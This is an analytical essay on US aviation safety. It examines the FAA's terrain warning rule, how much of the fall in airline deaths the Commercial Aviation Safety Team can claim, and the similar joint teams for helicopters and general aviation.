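The pledge covered only the association's members. They operated about 85 percent of the jets flying under Part 121 but few of the propeller aircraft that served smaller cities. The FAA's final rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), shows the gap in figures.

| | Jets | Turboprops |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the Part 121 fleet | 5,362 | 1,545 |
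| Equipped or on order by mid-1999 | 3,173 (59%) | 165 (11%) |
| Accidents that only the enhanced device would have prevented, per million flight hours | 0.038 | 0.118 |

The voluntary effort had therefore made the least progress among the aircraft with the highest estimated risk per hour. The turboprop rate is based on only two accidents, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The delay also occurred partly because the first version of the device worked only with digital avionics, as FlightGlobal noted, and many older aircraft had analogue instruments.

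The rule covered every turbine-powered airliner under Part 121, and charter and private turbine aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats. Aircraft built after 29 March 2002 needed the device from the start, and older ones needed it by 29 March 2005. (SKYbrary gives March 2003 for new aircraft, but the date in the rule is 2002.) Airlines also had to install the terrain display, which might prevent more crashes than the alarms, according to a government study, because crews could steer away long before an alarm sounded.

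Several operators asked for exemptions or more time. Piedmont Airlines wanted the FAA to leave out turboprops, many of which had only recently received the older device. Northwest wanted to exempt aircraft it planned to retire before 2008. The Regional Airline Association, a full member of CAST, asked for five to eight years for turboprops, depending on their size. The FAA kept its timetable. It pointed out that Northwest might keep the old aircraft or sell them to another operator.

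The FAA exempted parachuting, firefighting and crop-spraying flights, and it let smaller charter and private aircraft use a cheaper version of the warning system without a display. The business aviation association, NBAA (2000), still complained that the decision seemed to ignore its members' excellent safety record.

The pledge and the rule also helped each other. The FAA excluded aircraft that airlines had chosen to equip from its cost and benefit estimates. For the rest of the Part 121 fleet, it estimated benefits of $494 million and costs of $151 million. Voluntary purchases helped keep the rule's cost below $100 million in any one year, the threshold for an additional federal review. The prospect of a rule, in turn, attracted new manufacturers, and AlliedSignal cut its prices in response.

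### Whether the devices prevented crashes

The NTSB found that crashes of this kind had declined among US airlines after the first devices arrived in the 1970s. Crews had also reported many cases of an alarm saving them. Better radar, training and navigation could also explain the decline, but the crews' reports make it unlikely that the devices had no effect.

AlliedSignal compared turboprops with and without the older device and estimated that it had cut the risk of flying into terrain by a factor of 20 to 30. The company stood to profit from the new rule, and the FAA document gives only the result.

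For the enhanced device, the FAA relied mainly on studies by the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research laboratory. Volpe researchers reconstructed past crashes and estimated what each device would have done.

| Crashes studied | Older device would have prevented | Enhanced device would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 44 private and corporate flights, 1985–94 | 33 (75%) | 42 (95%) |
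| 9 airline and charter flights worldwide, 1985–95 | 4 (44%) | 9 (100%) |

These figures assume that the equipment works and that pilots respond. The nine airline and charter crashes were a sample from more than 100 fatal ones. The older device should have prevented four of the nine, but it was disconnected or faulty in two, and the crew reacted too late in the other two. The Regional Airline Association argued that the real common cause was crews' failure to follow procedures. The FAA answered that no accident has only one cause.

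The record after the rule was very good at first. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, told CAST that no US-registered aeroplane with the device had ever had such an accident. The FAA's accident office knew of none worldwide. By then the device protected at least 95 percent of the people flying on US airlines.

These crashes were already so rare that the US record alone is weaker evidence of the device's effect than it seems. US commercial aircraft flew nearly 18 million hours in 1999, according to GAO. At the FAA's rate for jets, 0.038 accidents per million hours, that is about 0.7 accidents a year. If aircraft with the enhanced device flew half of those hours between 2000 and 2006, they would have had about two accidents on average even if the device did nothing, with about a one-in-seven chance of having none. The reconstructions and the worldwide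 record make a large effect much more likely than this calculation alone does.

The perfect record did not last. In 2010 an Airblue airliner flew into hills near Islamabad despite repeated terrain warnings, and all 152 people on board died. In 2013 a UPS cargo aircraft with the enhanced device crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots.

### What CAST added

Most large US airlines would probably have installed the device at about the same time without CAST. CAST did not invent the device, and others recommended it and promised to install it first. American's order, the NTSB's recommendation and the commission's endorsement all came before CAST's analysis team began work in autumn 1997. The FAA proposed the rule three months before the team delivered its report, though FAA staff sat on the joint teams and may have carried ideas from one process to the other.

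The team's main contribution was agreement that terrain warnings should be a priority. Some manufacturers and private operators argued that better training would do more good than what several commenters on the proposal called "another expensive electronic box". Elsewhere in the final rule, the FAA wrote that the joint airline team had recognised the limits of training and made terrain warnings its "primary intervention strategy". Because CAST included airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions, critics found it harder to dismiss the device as something only the regulator wanted.

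That agreement did not settle the timetable, and the regional airlines asked for more time. Private aviation groups asked the FAA to delay until a parallel joint team had reported. The FAA refused and wrote that further waiting while people died would be "a dereliction of duty".

CAST's safety enhancement also included procedures for installing the equipment and responding to its alarms. The Independent Pilots Association, a union outside CAST, had criticised the FAA for not adding a specific training requirement to the rule. The FAA relied on existing rules that airlines must train crews on any new equipment, and it required instructions in the flight manual. American had started training even earlier, adding terrain escapes to its simulator sessions after Cali, so here too CAST spread a practice that others had begun.

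CAST may have had more influence on foreign-registered aircraft, which the FAA's rule did not cover. AeroSafety World reported that a sister team for the Americas implemented many of CAST's terrain and landing measures, including some on aircraft equipment. ICAO adopted its own standard, with a deadline of 1 January 2007 for larger turbine aeroplanes.

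## How much of the fall in airline deaths the team can claim

CAST's reputation depends more on the overall fall in airline deaths than on any one device, such as the terrain warning. Supporters usually describe that fall with one of three figures, 80, 73 or 83 percent. These measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as successive estimates, and only the 80 percent figure has an official result based on counted accidents.

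### The target, the estimate and the reported fall

The 80 percent figure was a target. The FAA's *Goal Descriptions* define it as a cut in fatal airline accidents per 100,000 departures, from the 1994–96 level, by the end of fiscal year 2007 on 30 September. Because crashes are irregular, the FAA used a three-year average. At the deadline that average was 0.022, against a target of 0.010. *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, the 2007 results from the FAA's parent, the Transportation Department, lists the goal as missed and puts the fall at 63 percent. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported about 65 percent. AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* attributes the 65 percent figure to The New York Times and notes that the data exclude the terrorist attacks of 2001.

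The official numbers are slightly inconsistent. If a rate of 0.010 was an 80 percent cut, the baseline was about 0.050, and a drop to 0.022 is 56 percent. A 63 percent fall to 0.022 implies a baseline of about 0.059. The observed fall in the accident rate was therefore roughly 55 to 65 percent.

CAST's measurement team produced the 73 percent figure by estimating how much CAST's plan would have reduced the risk from past accidents. According to AeroSafety World, the team used data on US fatal accidents and hull losses from 1987 to 2000, excluding security-related events, and assumed the plan's 2007 level of implementation. The estimate doesn't count any later accidents. The same article opens by saying that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent", which presents the estimate as an observed decline. Aviation Week's *CAST Aims To Reduce Air Transport Fatality Risk* gives 73 percent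 by 2007 as CAST's aim, so the number may have started as a projection.

The estimate is probably too high. CAST's analysts based many of their remedies on crashes from this period, and the measurement team then scored the remedies against crashes from the same years. A remedy designed around a known crash will usually work better against that crash than against later ones.

The 83 percent figure refers to a fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. It appears in *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage*, a NASA article about CAST winning the 2008 Collier Trophy, an aviation prize. The article relies on the prize nomination by the airlines' trade association, which is a member of CAST. The FAA describes the figure as an observed fall but doesn't show how it was calculated. It could come from a count of real accidents weighted by severity, or from a later run of the measurement team's model.

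| Figure | Measure | Baseline and period | Left out | Observed or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, three-year average | 1994–96 to fiscal 2007 | Terrorist attacks | A target; the observed fall was 55–65% |
| 73% | Share of fatality risk that the plan should remove | Accidents of 1987–2000, plan as of 2007 | All security-related events | Modelled |
| 83% | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | Not given with the figure | Worded as observed, method not given |

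Some later accounts give CAST more credit than the FAA did. An FAA text published by the road safety regulator NHTSA (2016) describes the safety record as "due in part" to voluntary work and lists new aircraft and regulations alongside CAST. *CAST Safety Enhancements*, an online reference page, attributes the whole 83 percent to CAST's measures and changes the date to 2007.

### What the auditors could check in 2000

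GAO's audit came too early to judge results, but it explains why they would be hard to judge later. The airline agenda covered 79 percent of the 85 fatal accidents of 1988–97, but CAST's teams worked on only 43 of the 85, about half, because accidents involving small commuter planes were assigned to the private-flying group. Those 43 accidents caused 1,151 of the 1,756 deaths, or 66 percent. A single act of sabotage caused another 270 deaths, and if it is excluded, the 43 accidents account for 77 percent.

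Twelve of the remaining accidents killed one person each on the ground, usually a worker near the gate. The fatal accident rate counts a worker struck by a propeller the same as a crash that kills 200 people. GAO pointed out that preventing these ground deaths would cut the rate more than preventing either every large-aircraft crash into terrain or every large-aircraft crash on landing. CAST focused on crashes that could kill many people, which was better for saving lives but made the official target almost impossible to meet. Excluding small commuter planes, preventing all six kinds of accident would have cut the total from 61 to 18, or by 70 percent.

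Five teams were already carrying out remedies. Three of them dealt with cabin matters such as carry-on bags, which left two airline teams. One of those two, the engine team, was the only team that could assess its results.

Engine bursts had caused only two fatal accidents in ten years. At that rate, there is a 37 percent chance of five years without one even if nobody changes anything, so such a period would be weak evidence that safety had improved. The team instead counted all engine bursts with severe or serious consequences, which happened about 1.5 times a year, and aimed to halve their rate from 0.9 to 0.45 per 10 million departures. It also counted the cracks that inspectors found in engine disks, which FAA staff expected about once in every 25,000 inspections. The auditors thought it might take two to five years to judge the new inspections, even with these more frequent events.

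The terrain team was considering a similar measure, the number of times an alert sounded. According to the manufacturer, alerts had allowed pilots to avoid 14 crashes by the end of 1999. But most of the teams had no such plan, and GAO warned that a few years without a given type of accident would not mean that anyone had solved the problem.

The agencies also disagreed on how to measure the overall goal. The Transportation Department counted fatal accidents per flight hour, while the FAA and CAST counted them per departure. The auditors preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen around take-off and landing, and officials accepted this.

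The choice between departures and flight hours mattered less than the decision to count fatal accidents at all. In *Measure for Measure*, the MIT statistician Barnett (2007) compared common safety measures with a passenger's actual chance of dying on a US airline flight in each year from 1987 to 2006. The correlation with that risk was 0.41 for fatal accidents per departure and 0.35 for fatal accidents per flight hour, where 1 would mean that the measure and the risk always moved together. Neither rate gives passengers a good indication of whether flying became more or less deadly in a given year.

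### Luck in the baseline

A fall looks larger than it was if the starting years were unlucky. Suppose the underlying rate was 4.5 fatal accidents a year, but airlines happened to have six a year during the baseline period, and the average later dropped to two. The recorded fall would be 67 percent, although the underlying rate fell by 56 percent.

Fatal accidents fell from an average of six a year in 1994–96, the real baseline, to two a year in the last three years before the deadline. The baseline was not unusually high, since the average from 1988 to 1997 was 8.5 a year with small commuter planes included and 6.1 without them.

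Deaths were unusually high in the baseline years of 1994–96, averaging 266 a year, compared with 176 a year over the decade, or 149 without the sabotage. In the last three years before the deadline they averaged 28 a year, which is 89 percent below the baseline and 81 percent below the decade's average without the sabotage. Starting from the run of crashes in the mid-1990s therefore exaggerates the fall in deaths somewhat, but hardly affects the fall in accidents.

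Small numbers are a bigger problem than the choice of years. Over three years, a drop from six accidents a year to two is a drop from 18 accidents to six. With counts this low, a standard 95 percent range for the true change runs from a fall of about 12 percent to one of about 89 percent. The team missed its target, but either result would have been weak evidence about whether its work succeeded. A single accident could decide whether the target was met. One fatal accident in 2007 was a mechanic's fall to the pavement as he tried to close the door of a parked charter jet in a rainstorm. Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive and former CAST co-chair, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the sample was too small to be useful.

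### Most of the fall came early

Timing is another test, because if CAST's projects caused the fall in the accident rate, most of the fall should have come after members put the projects into effect. The Transportation Department's figures show the three-year average rate at the end of each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
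| Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

By 2002 the rate had already fallen 85 to 90 percent of the way from its 1994–96 baseline to its 2007 level. The 2002 average covers flights from October 1999 to September 2002. In April 2000, only two of the airline teams had begun putting remedies into effect. CAST received the analysis of loss of control, the leading cause of fatal accidents, in December 2000, and its turbulence projects began in 2003. Most of CAST's plan therefore came too late to explain most of the fall, though some early projects may have worked quickly, and many airlines were already buying terrain warning systems.

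The rate improved slightly more until 2005 and then rose again. FlightGlobal reported that fatal accidents at Chicago's Midway airport and at Lexington, Kentucky, had pushed the FAA over its limit for the year, and that the agency was looking for new ways to measure progress. Chance could also explain much of this pattern, including the steep early drop, so the timing weakens CAST's claim but doesn't refute it.

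Turbulence accidents are the best place to look for a direct effect, since they injure people often enough to produce a trend. AeroSafety World reported in 2007 that CAST's turbulence projects, especially those on good practice and procedures, appeared to have reduced these accidents. The author had long taken part in CAST and had only about four years of results. Still, this is the kind of evidence the auditors had asked for, though it concerns injuries much more than deaths.

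### Newer aircraft, better training and stricter rules

Many other things were improving at the same time. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013), a review of the academic literature, lists more reliable engines, flight simulators, research on human error, better navigation and weather forecasting, and careful accident investigation.

Better equipment could have prevented many deaths. The three economists classified each accident by the event that set it off. By that method, equipment failure set off 31 percent of the fatal accidents on scheduled US airlines from 1990 to 2011, and those accidents accounted for 49 percent of the passenger deaths. Pilot error set off 27 percent of the fatal accidents, which accounted for 20 percent of the deaths.

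Bozin points out that new designs enter the fleet slowly, which makes new aircraft less likely to be the main cause of a fall that was largely complete by 2002. This argument applies less to new equipment, because airlines can fit better instruments and engine parts to aircraft they already own.

Training is harder to separate from CAST's work, because the team's projects on loss of control included training in advanced manoeuvres and in the use of automation. But airlines were also improving simulator training for their own reasons, as American did after the Cali crash. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the benefit came from CAST and how much from the airlines' own efforts.

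The 1997 move of commuter airlines to Part 121 is easier to examine. It brought stricter standards for crew training, duty hours and rest. Oster and colleagues give yearly averages for the small operators that stayed under Part 135, the old rules.

| | 1990–97 | 1998–2005 | 2006–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flights: fatal accidents | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scheduled flights: passenger deaths | 21.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
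| Unscheduled flights: fatal accidents | 8.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Unscheduled flights: passenger deaths | 22.5 | 16.6 | 10.5 |

Part of the fall for scheduled flights occurred only because airlines left the category. But Part 121's accident rate did not detectably rise when they joined it, which suggests that the commuter airlines had become safer. Some of this improvement would have happened without the new rules, because fatal accidents among unscheduled operators also fell by 45 percent between the first two periods.

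CAST's data for 1987–96 included the commuter flights that later moved to Part 121, so any comparison with those years credits CAST with part of what the FAA achieved by ordinary regulation.

### Other countries improved too

There is no clean comparison country with similar airlines and no joint team. Bozin gives 0.5 hull losses per million departures for the United States and Canada in 1988–97, 0.5 for Oceania and 0.6 for the European countries that shared a joint aviation authority. The European rate was close to the North American one, but those countries are not a clean control group because their joint authority belonged to CAST and Europe had its own similar initiative involving manufacturers, associations and regulators.

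IATA (2008), the international airlines' trade association, reported that the worldwide accident rate fell 44 percent in the ten years from 1998, from 1.34 to 0.75 per million flights. William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, calculated that the world would have had 30 major accidents in 2006 at the 1996 rate, but it had 11. That is a fall of 63 percent, the same as the official American figure, though the two measures differ. CAST can claim a little of the improvement abroad, since China, for example, had committed to 27 of its measures. But airlines everywhere also had better engines and cockpit instruments, which probably contributed more.

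Barnett offers the best independent estimates of the danger to passengers. His preferred measure is the chance that someone who picks a flight at random will die on it. He calculates it by adding up the share of passengers killed in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. The measurement team's severity weighting follows the same idea. His figures cover scheduled passenger jets and leave out terrorism and other crimes.

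| Death risk per flight | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–06 | Fall from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights in rich countries | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 70 million | 81% |
| International flights between rich countries | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 9 million | 33% |
| Flights within the developing world | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2 million | 75% |

American flights make up a large part of the first row, so the 81 percent supports the view that the risk of death on them fell by about four-fifths. But it does little to explain why. The risk in the first row had already fallen by 69 percent between the 1980s and the 1990s, almost entirely before CAST existed, and after 2000 the risk fell nearly as steeply in developing countries as in rich ones.

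International flights between rich countries suggest that equipment doesn't explain everything. Their airlines could buy the same aircraft and simulators, yet their risk fell by only a third, less than on domestic flights. All of these estimates depend on few crashes, however, and one more or one fewer could change a row considerably.

A later study by Barnett put the death risk in the United States and 21 other rich countries combined at 1 in 14 million flights for 2000–07, compared with 1 in 2 million for a middle group of countries. Oster and colleagues, who cite that study, also found little difference in safety among the major airlines of the developed world during the previous decade.

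Better methods may have spread as well as better technology. Flight International, a trade magazine, credited technology with most of the past century's gains, but attributed the last burst, in the 1990s, to a shift towards using data to manage risks before they caused a crash. CAST's approach is similar, though the magazine also noted that worldwide improvement had stopped after 2003.

### A second goal and the record since 2008

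CAST adopted a new charter in 2011 with the goal of halving fatality risk between 2010 and 2025, as its industry co-chair, Ken Hylander of Delta, said in AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011). The FAA had already changed its own measure in fiscal 2008, according to a White House performance summary. It began counting all deaths, including those of workers and others on the ground, per 100 million people on board, and aimed to halve that rate by 2025.

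The new measure gives a crash with many deaths more weight, but it swings even more than the old one. The FAA's *Portfolio of Goals* gives a limit of 8.7 for fiscal 2008 and an actual rate of 0.4. The actual rate was then 6.7 in 2009, 0.3 in 2010 and zero in 2011. The FAA's published goal for 2024–25 set a limit of 4.4 for the year ending 30 September 2025. Airlines could therefore meet the final target in most years without becoming any safer, and miss it because of one crash.

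The rate for 2009 was high because a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo that February, killing 50 people. The next disaster on that scale came almost 16 years later, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67. In the years between, besides the deaths in the UPS cargo crash of 2013, one passenger died in 2018 when an engine failed on a Southwest flight, and another died in 2019 when a commuter plane overran a runway in Alaska.

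Luck is very unlikely to explain such a long run with so few fatal accidents. Oster and colleagues count about 22 accidents, excluding terrorist attacks, that killed passengers on scheduled US airlines from 1990 to 2011, an average of one a year. There were four from February 2009 to January 2025, including the disasters at both ends of that period. At the earlier rate there would have been about 16, and the probability of four or fewer would be less than one in a thousand.

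The risk of death per flight shows less progress. Everyone on the airliner died in two crashes out of very roughly 150 million flights, which gives a risk of about 1 in 75 million. That is not clearly better than Barnett's 1 in 70 million for 2000–06, although his figure covers only jets and includes other countries. The low risk of the mid-2000s lasted, but this rough count does not show that it halved again.

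The FAA almost certainly missed its target because of the 2025 collision. With 67 deaths, the rate could be below 4.4 only if US airlines had carried more than 1.5 billion people that year, and they carry about a billion. CAST's goal is harder to judge. Comparing single years would show a sharp rise, since hardly anyone died in 2010, while an estimate of underlying risk would depend on the model. In November 2025 another UPS cargo jet crashed on take-off from Louisville after losing an engine, killing its three crew and at least 11 people on the ground.

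By 2007 CAST had created a team for remaining risks, which covered both midair collisions and cargo flights. But a long period without accidents of these kinds could not show whether the risks were under control. Oster and colleagues quote Lofquist, a safety researcher who made the general point in 2010 that when nothing happens, we don't know whether the safety system or luck is the reason.

The pilots' union, ALPA, also shares the credit more widely than some of CAST's admirers do. Its *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety* praises CAST for its part in the first 12 years of the run, but counts the stricter pilot qualifications required by a 2010 law among the most profound improvements. ALPA belongs to CAST and campaigns to keep the qualifications, so it has an interest in both claims.

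### The strongest claim for CAST

CAST can most plausibly claim to have helped keep the accident rate low. Its projects mainly addressed the kinds of accident that had killed the most people, and the low rate then lasted far longer than could be explained by luck. Getting many airlines to adopt the same known remedies should have this effect, because some of them would otherwise have acted late or not at all.

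CAST has a weaker claim to have caused the original fall, since most of that fall came before most of its projects. Over the whole period, the risk of dying on a US airline flight dropped by roughly four-fifths. The evidence supports the claim that CAST contributed to this drop, but isn't enough to put a percentage on its share.

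## The same design tried on helicopters and private flying

Government and industry copied CAST's method in two other parts of aviation. They set up joint bodies for helicopters and for general aviation, which covers most flying outside the scheduled airlines, from weekend pilots to corporate jets. No other country offers a clean test of CAST, but in the United States both sectors deal with the same FAA and NTSB as the airlines, so their results help to show whether the method works under other conditions. The two cases overlap somewhat, because American general aviation figures include many helicopters.

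### An 80 percent goal for all helicopters

In September 2005, after several well-publicised fatal crashes, the professional society now called the Vertical Flight Society held a helicopter safety conference in Montréal. The society says more than 250 people from 13 countries attended, including operators, manufacturers, regulators and accident investigators. US helicopters had averaged 8.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1999–2003, with no sign of improvement. The conference led to the International Helicopter Safety Team (IHST), which aimed to cut the accident rate by 80 percent from its 2001–05 level by 2016.

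IHST copied CAST's analysis, implementation and measurement teams and worked through regional branches. The American branch became the US Helicopter Safety Team (USHST). In 2006, European regulators, manufacturers and operators formed the European Helicopter Safety Team, which analysed 325 accidents from 2000 to 2005 and published manuals, checklists and training leaflets.

CAST dealt with scheduled airlines in one country, whereas IHST took on every civil helicopter in the world, including crop sprayers, air ambulances and offshore transport. According to Head (2016), in *What we don't know has hurt us*, IHST included them all because most people don't distinguish between kinds of helicopter, so any crash harms the whole industry's reputation, and because nobody had separate flight hours for each kind of work. IHST also counted all accidents, not only fatal ones, partly because fatal crashes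 were few and often left little evidence.

The founders also chose to avoid new regulation. Hirschberg (2020), who ran the society that had organised the conference, writes in *Looking Back from 2020* that they considered regulation controversial and slow, and looked for voluntary measures that would be easier to agree on.

### A fall that was mostly arithmetic

IHST missed its goal by a wide margin.

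| Period | US helicopter accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| 2001–05 (baseline) | 7.97 |
| 2006 | 4.47 |
| 2014 | 4.26 or 3.64, depending on the source |
| 2016 | 3.45 |
| 2017 | 3.55 |
| Fiscal 2019 | 3.35 |
| Goal for 2016 | 1.59 |

The higher figure for 2014 comes from Head and the lower one from FlightGlobal, though both cite IHST as their source. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from AviationPros' *U.S. Helicopter Accident Rate Levels Off During 2017* (2018).

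Most of the fall came in the first year, largely because the team began using better estimates of flight hours, based on manufacturers' data. The baseline relied on an FAA survey that underestimated how much helicopters flew, which made the accident rate look too high. Roy Fox, a former safety chief at Bell Helicopter, told Head that "we knew it was wrong", but that IHST used the figure because it was the one the public knew. There were also fewer accidents in 2006. From then until fiscal 2019, the rate fell only another 25 percent.

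The worldwide accident rate also stopped falling early. AIN's *Helo Accident Rate Drops* (2009) reported a fall from 9.4 accidents per 100,000 hours to 6.2 in 2008 and suggested that the team's work might be having an effect. Hirschberg gives the same starting rate and about 6.5 for 2011. In November 2011, FlightGlobal reported that operators were far off track for the 80 percent cut.

Counting accidents avoids the problem of estimating hours, and the US total fell from 205 in 2003 to 138 in 2014. But the financial crisis and later a collapse in oil prices reduced flying, which may explain part of the decline. Fatal accidents showed no similar improvement. Fiscal 2013 had 37 fatal accidents, the most since 1994, and they killed 74 people.

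IHST later reported better results from 50 countries. Accidents fell 29 percent and fatal accidents 31 percent between 2013 and 2016, according to Mark's *International Helicopter Safety Team Reports Decline in Accidents Around the World*. The United States had an unusually bad year in 2013, so measuring from that year probably exaggerates the progress.

### Poor evidence and weak remedies

The American analysis team found incomplete data in around 80 percent of the accidents it studied. Few helicopters had to carry flight recorders, and in 2006 NTSB investigators travelled to only 14.5 percent of US helicopter crash sites. For another 29 percent of accidents, the official report relied entirely on what the operator said. One such report repeated the operator's explanation that the helicopter had rolled over during landing, but the pilot had run out of fuel.

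The analysts therefore put cockpit recorders first among their recommendations and better investigations second. The industry largely ignored the advice on recorders. Many of the other leading recommendations concerned pilots' training and judgement, and Head suspects this was partly because nobody had the evidence to find deeper causes.

Counting all accidents equally also led the team to give survival after a crash a low priority. Fires after a crash occurred in 9 percent of the accidents studied, but those accidents caused 48 percent of the deaths, so CAST's severity weighting would have moved survival much higher. The FAA had required a known remedy, crash-resistant fuel systems, in newly certified helicopter designs since 1994, but manufacturers were still building older designs without them.

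IHST mainly produced guidance in the form of "toolkits" on training, maintenance and risk assessment, along with bulletins and videos. In March 2014 its American measurement team reported "stagnancy and regression" in most of the accident categories it examined. The team could not tell whether operators were using the guidance.

Hirschberg argues that IHST's recommendations could have achieved the 80 percent cut if operators had followed them. He points out that operators with a formal safety management system had far fewer accidents. But careful operators are also more likely to adopt such a system, so the comparison probably overstates its effect. He is more convincing about uptake, because he admits that private and other small operators had largely not adopted the recommendations. His society, which helped found IHST, concluded that it "may indeed be time for a more regulatory-oriented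 approach".

He wrote this weeks after a helicopter crash near Los Angeles killed the basketball star Kobe Bryant and eight other people. Senator Dianne Feinstein had asked the FAA to require terrain warning systems on all commercial helicopters, at up to $35,000 each. The FAA had issued its rule for airliners 20 years earlier.

### New names and new goals

The poor results only partly explain the reorganisation that followed. After the bad year in 2013, the FAA pressed IHST to focus on fatal accidents, and in 2016 IHST adopted a goal of zero accidents. The European team closed that year, when its ten-year programme ended, and Europe's aviation safety agency continued the team's work through a new network. IHST became a foundation in 2019. The Vertical Aviation Safety Team succeeded it in 2021 and also covers new kinds of aircraft that take off vertically.

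The American branch reorganised its working groups in 2017. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Helicopter Safety Team Regroups for Accident-Reduction Effort* (2017) gives its new goal as 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours by 2019. The preliminary rate for 2016 was already 0.51, so the rate could have risen by nearly a fifth and still met the goal.

More recent results are better. In 2024, US helicopters had their fewest fatal accidents and lowest fatal accident rate in 25 years, according to Vertical Aviation International's *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* (2025). In *The Safety Dividend*, Huber credits flight data monitoring, autopilots on light helicopters, better simulators and a stronger safety culture. The rates are less certain than the accident counts because Vertical Aviation International's *Rotorcraft Accident Dashboard* (2025) used flight hours from an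 FAA forecast for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

The American team now sets separate goals for different kinds of flying, which shows where progress is lacking. USHST (2025) gives these five-year averages of fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

| Kind of helicopter flying | Starting level | Goal for 2029 | 2021 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and other general flying | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
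| Carrying loads outside the aircraft | 1.73 | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| Charter and commuter | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Agricultural | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.48 |

Charter and commuter flights, which most resemble airline service, have the lowest rate, but it has not improved. The averages mostly cover years before the new goals took effect, so they are weak evidence of whether those goals are working.

### A goal of 350 fatal accidents

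The joint committee for private flying began in 1997 as the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee (GAJSC) and later replaced "Steering" with "Safety" in its name. From 1988 to 1997, general aviation had 4,386 fatal accidents, 98 percent of the US total, and 8,046 people died in them.

The FAA and its partners applied the two commissions' 80 percent target only to the airlines. For general aviation, they set a limit of 350 fatal accidents for 2007, 20 percent below the 437 they had projected if nothing changed. They limited the number of accidents rather than the rate because the FAA thought its estimates of flight hours, which came from a voluntary survey, were too unreliable.

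GAO pointed out in 2000 that the latest count, for 1999, was already 354. The interim limit for the next three years was even looser, at 379 a year, 7 percent more than in 1999. GAO calculated that an 80 percent cut from its own, higher projection would have meant 97 fatal accidents in 2007. FAA officials agreed that the goals should be more challenging.

The committee's next long-term goal, also modest, was to reduce the fatal accident rate by 10 percent between fiscal 2009 and 2018, to no more than one per 100,000 flight hours. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots that co-chairs the committee, reported in *GA industry surpasses 10-year safety goal* that pilots had beaten it. GAO's *General Aviation Safety* (2012) had already judged the goal insufficient, because an improved average could hide continuing danger in the riskiest kinds of flying.

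### Private flying since the committee's restart

In 2011 the committee reorganised itself around CAST's process. Its first working group, of about 25 specialists, studied 279 accidents in which pilots lost control while approaching or landing. The group proposed 28 measures, and the committee approved 23. A co-chair said a lack of investigative data sometimes made the analysis difficult.

The committee now has 46 measures, all voluntary. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) says the committee promotes them mainly through a quarterly newsletter. The sheet also gives the results up to fiscal 2024. The 2025 rate comes from the FAA (2026), which still treated the 2024 and 2025 figures as preliminary.

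| Fiscal year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Fatal accidents | 209 | 226 | 243 | 211 | 192 | 242 | 200 | 195 | – |

The rate was 1.2 in 1999, so it has roughly halved. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026) estimated the fiscal 2026 rate at 0.47 in January (winter issue) and 0.52 in late August (summer issue). Early estimates can be too low. The fiscal 2025 estimate was 0.52 in January of that year and ended at 0.61. AOPA, which uses calendar years, gets a lower rate for 2024 of 0.57, with 164 fatal accidents, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026).

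Part of the recent improvement in the rate comes from more flying. Between 2017–22 and 2023–24, the average rate fell by 20 percent, but the average number of fatal accidents fell by only 10 percent. Growth in estimated flight hours explains the rest. GAO warned in 2012 that the survey behind those estimates still had serious weaknesses.

The committee's targets have remained easy to meet. The limit was 0.92 for fiscal 2025 and 0.91 for 2026, although the rate had already fallen to 0.71 in 2023.

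The FAA calls the committee a key factor in the recent results, but the timing makes this hard to confirm. The committee approved half of its measures around 2012, and the rate was still 0.90 ten years later. Its industry co-chair, Sean Elliott, was more cautious than the FAA, writing in GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2025) that the committee was "by no means" the only cause of the improvement.

Some of the committee's work has had practical results. It supported a 2014 FAA policy that made it easier and cheaper to install instruments that warn of an approaching stall. It also helped extend a network of weather cameras from Alaska to other states. The FAA credits the Alaskan cameras with an 85 percent fall in weather-related accidents between 2007 and 2014, but they were in use before the committee took up the idea.

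Loss of control, the committee's first priority, still causes the most deaths. It caused 40 percent of fatal accidents in 2001–10. Walsh (2026), in *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows*, reports that it accounted for 44 percent of deaths in fixed-wing general aviation in 2016–25. The number of these deaths may still have fallen along with the total.

### What the airlines had that the others lacked

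| | Scheduled airlines | Helicopters | Private flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Mostly members of three associations | Many kinds of operator, large and small | Owners and pilots of over 275,000 aircraft |
| Crash evidence | Recorders and thorough investigations | Few recorders, often no site visit | Mostly no recorders |
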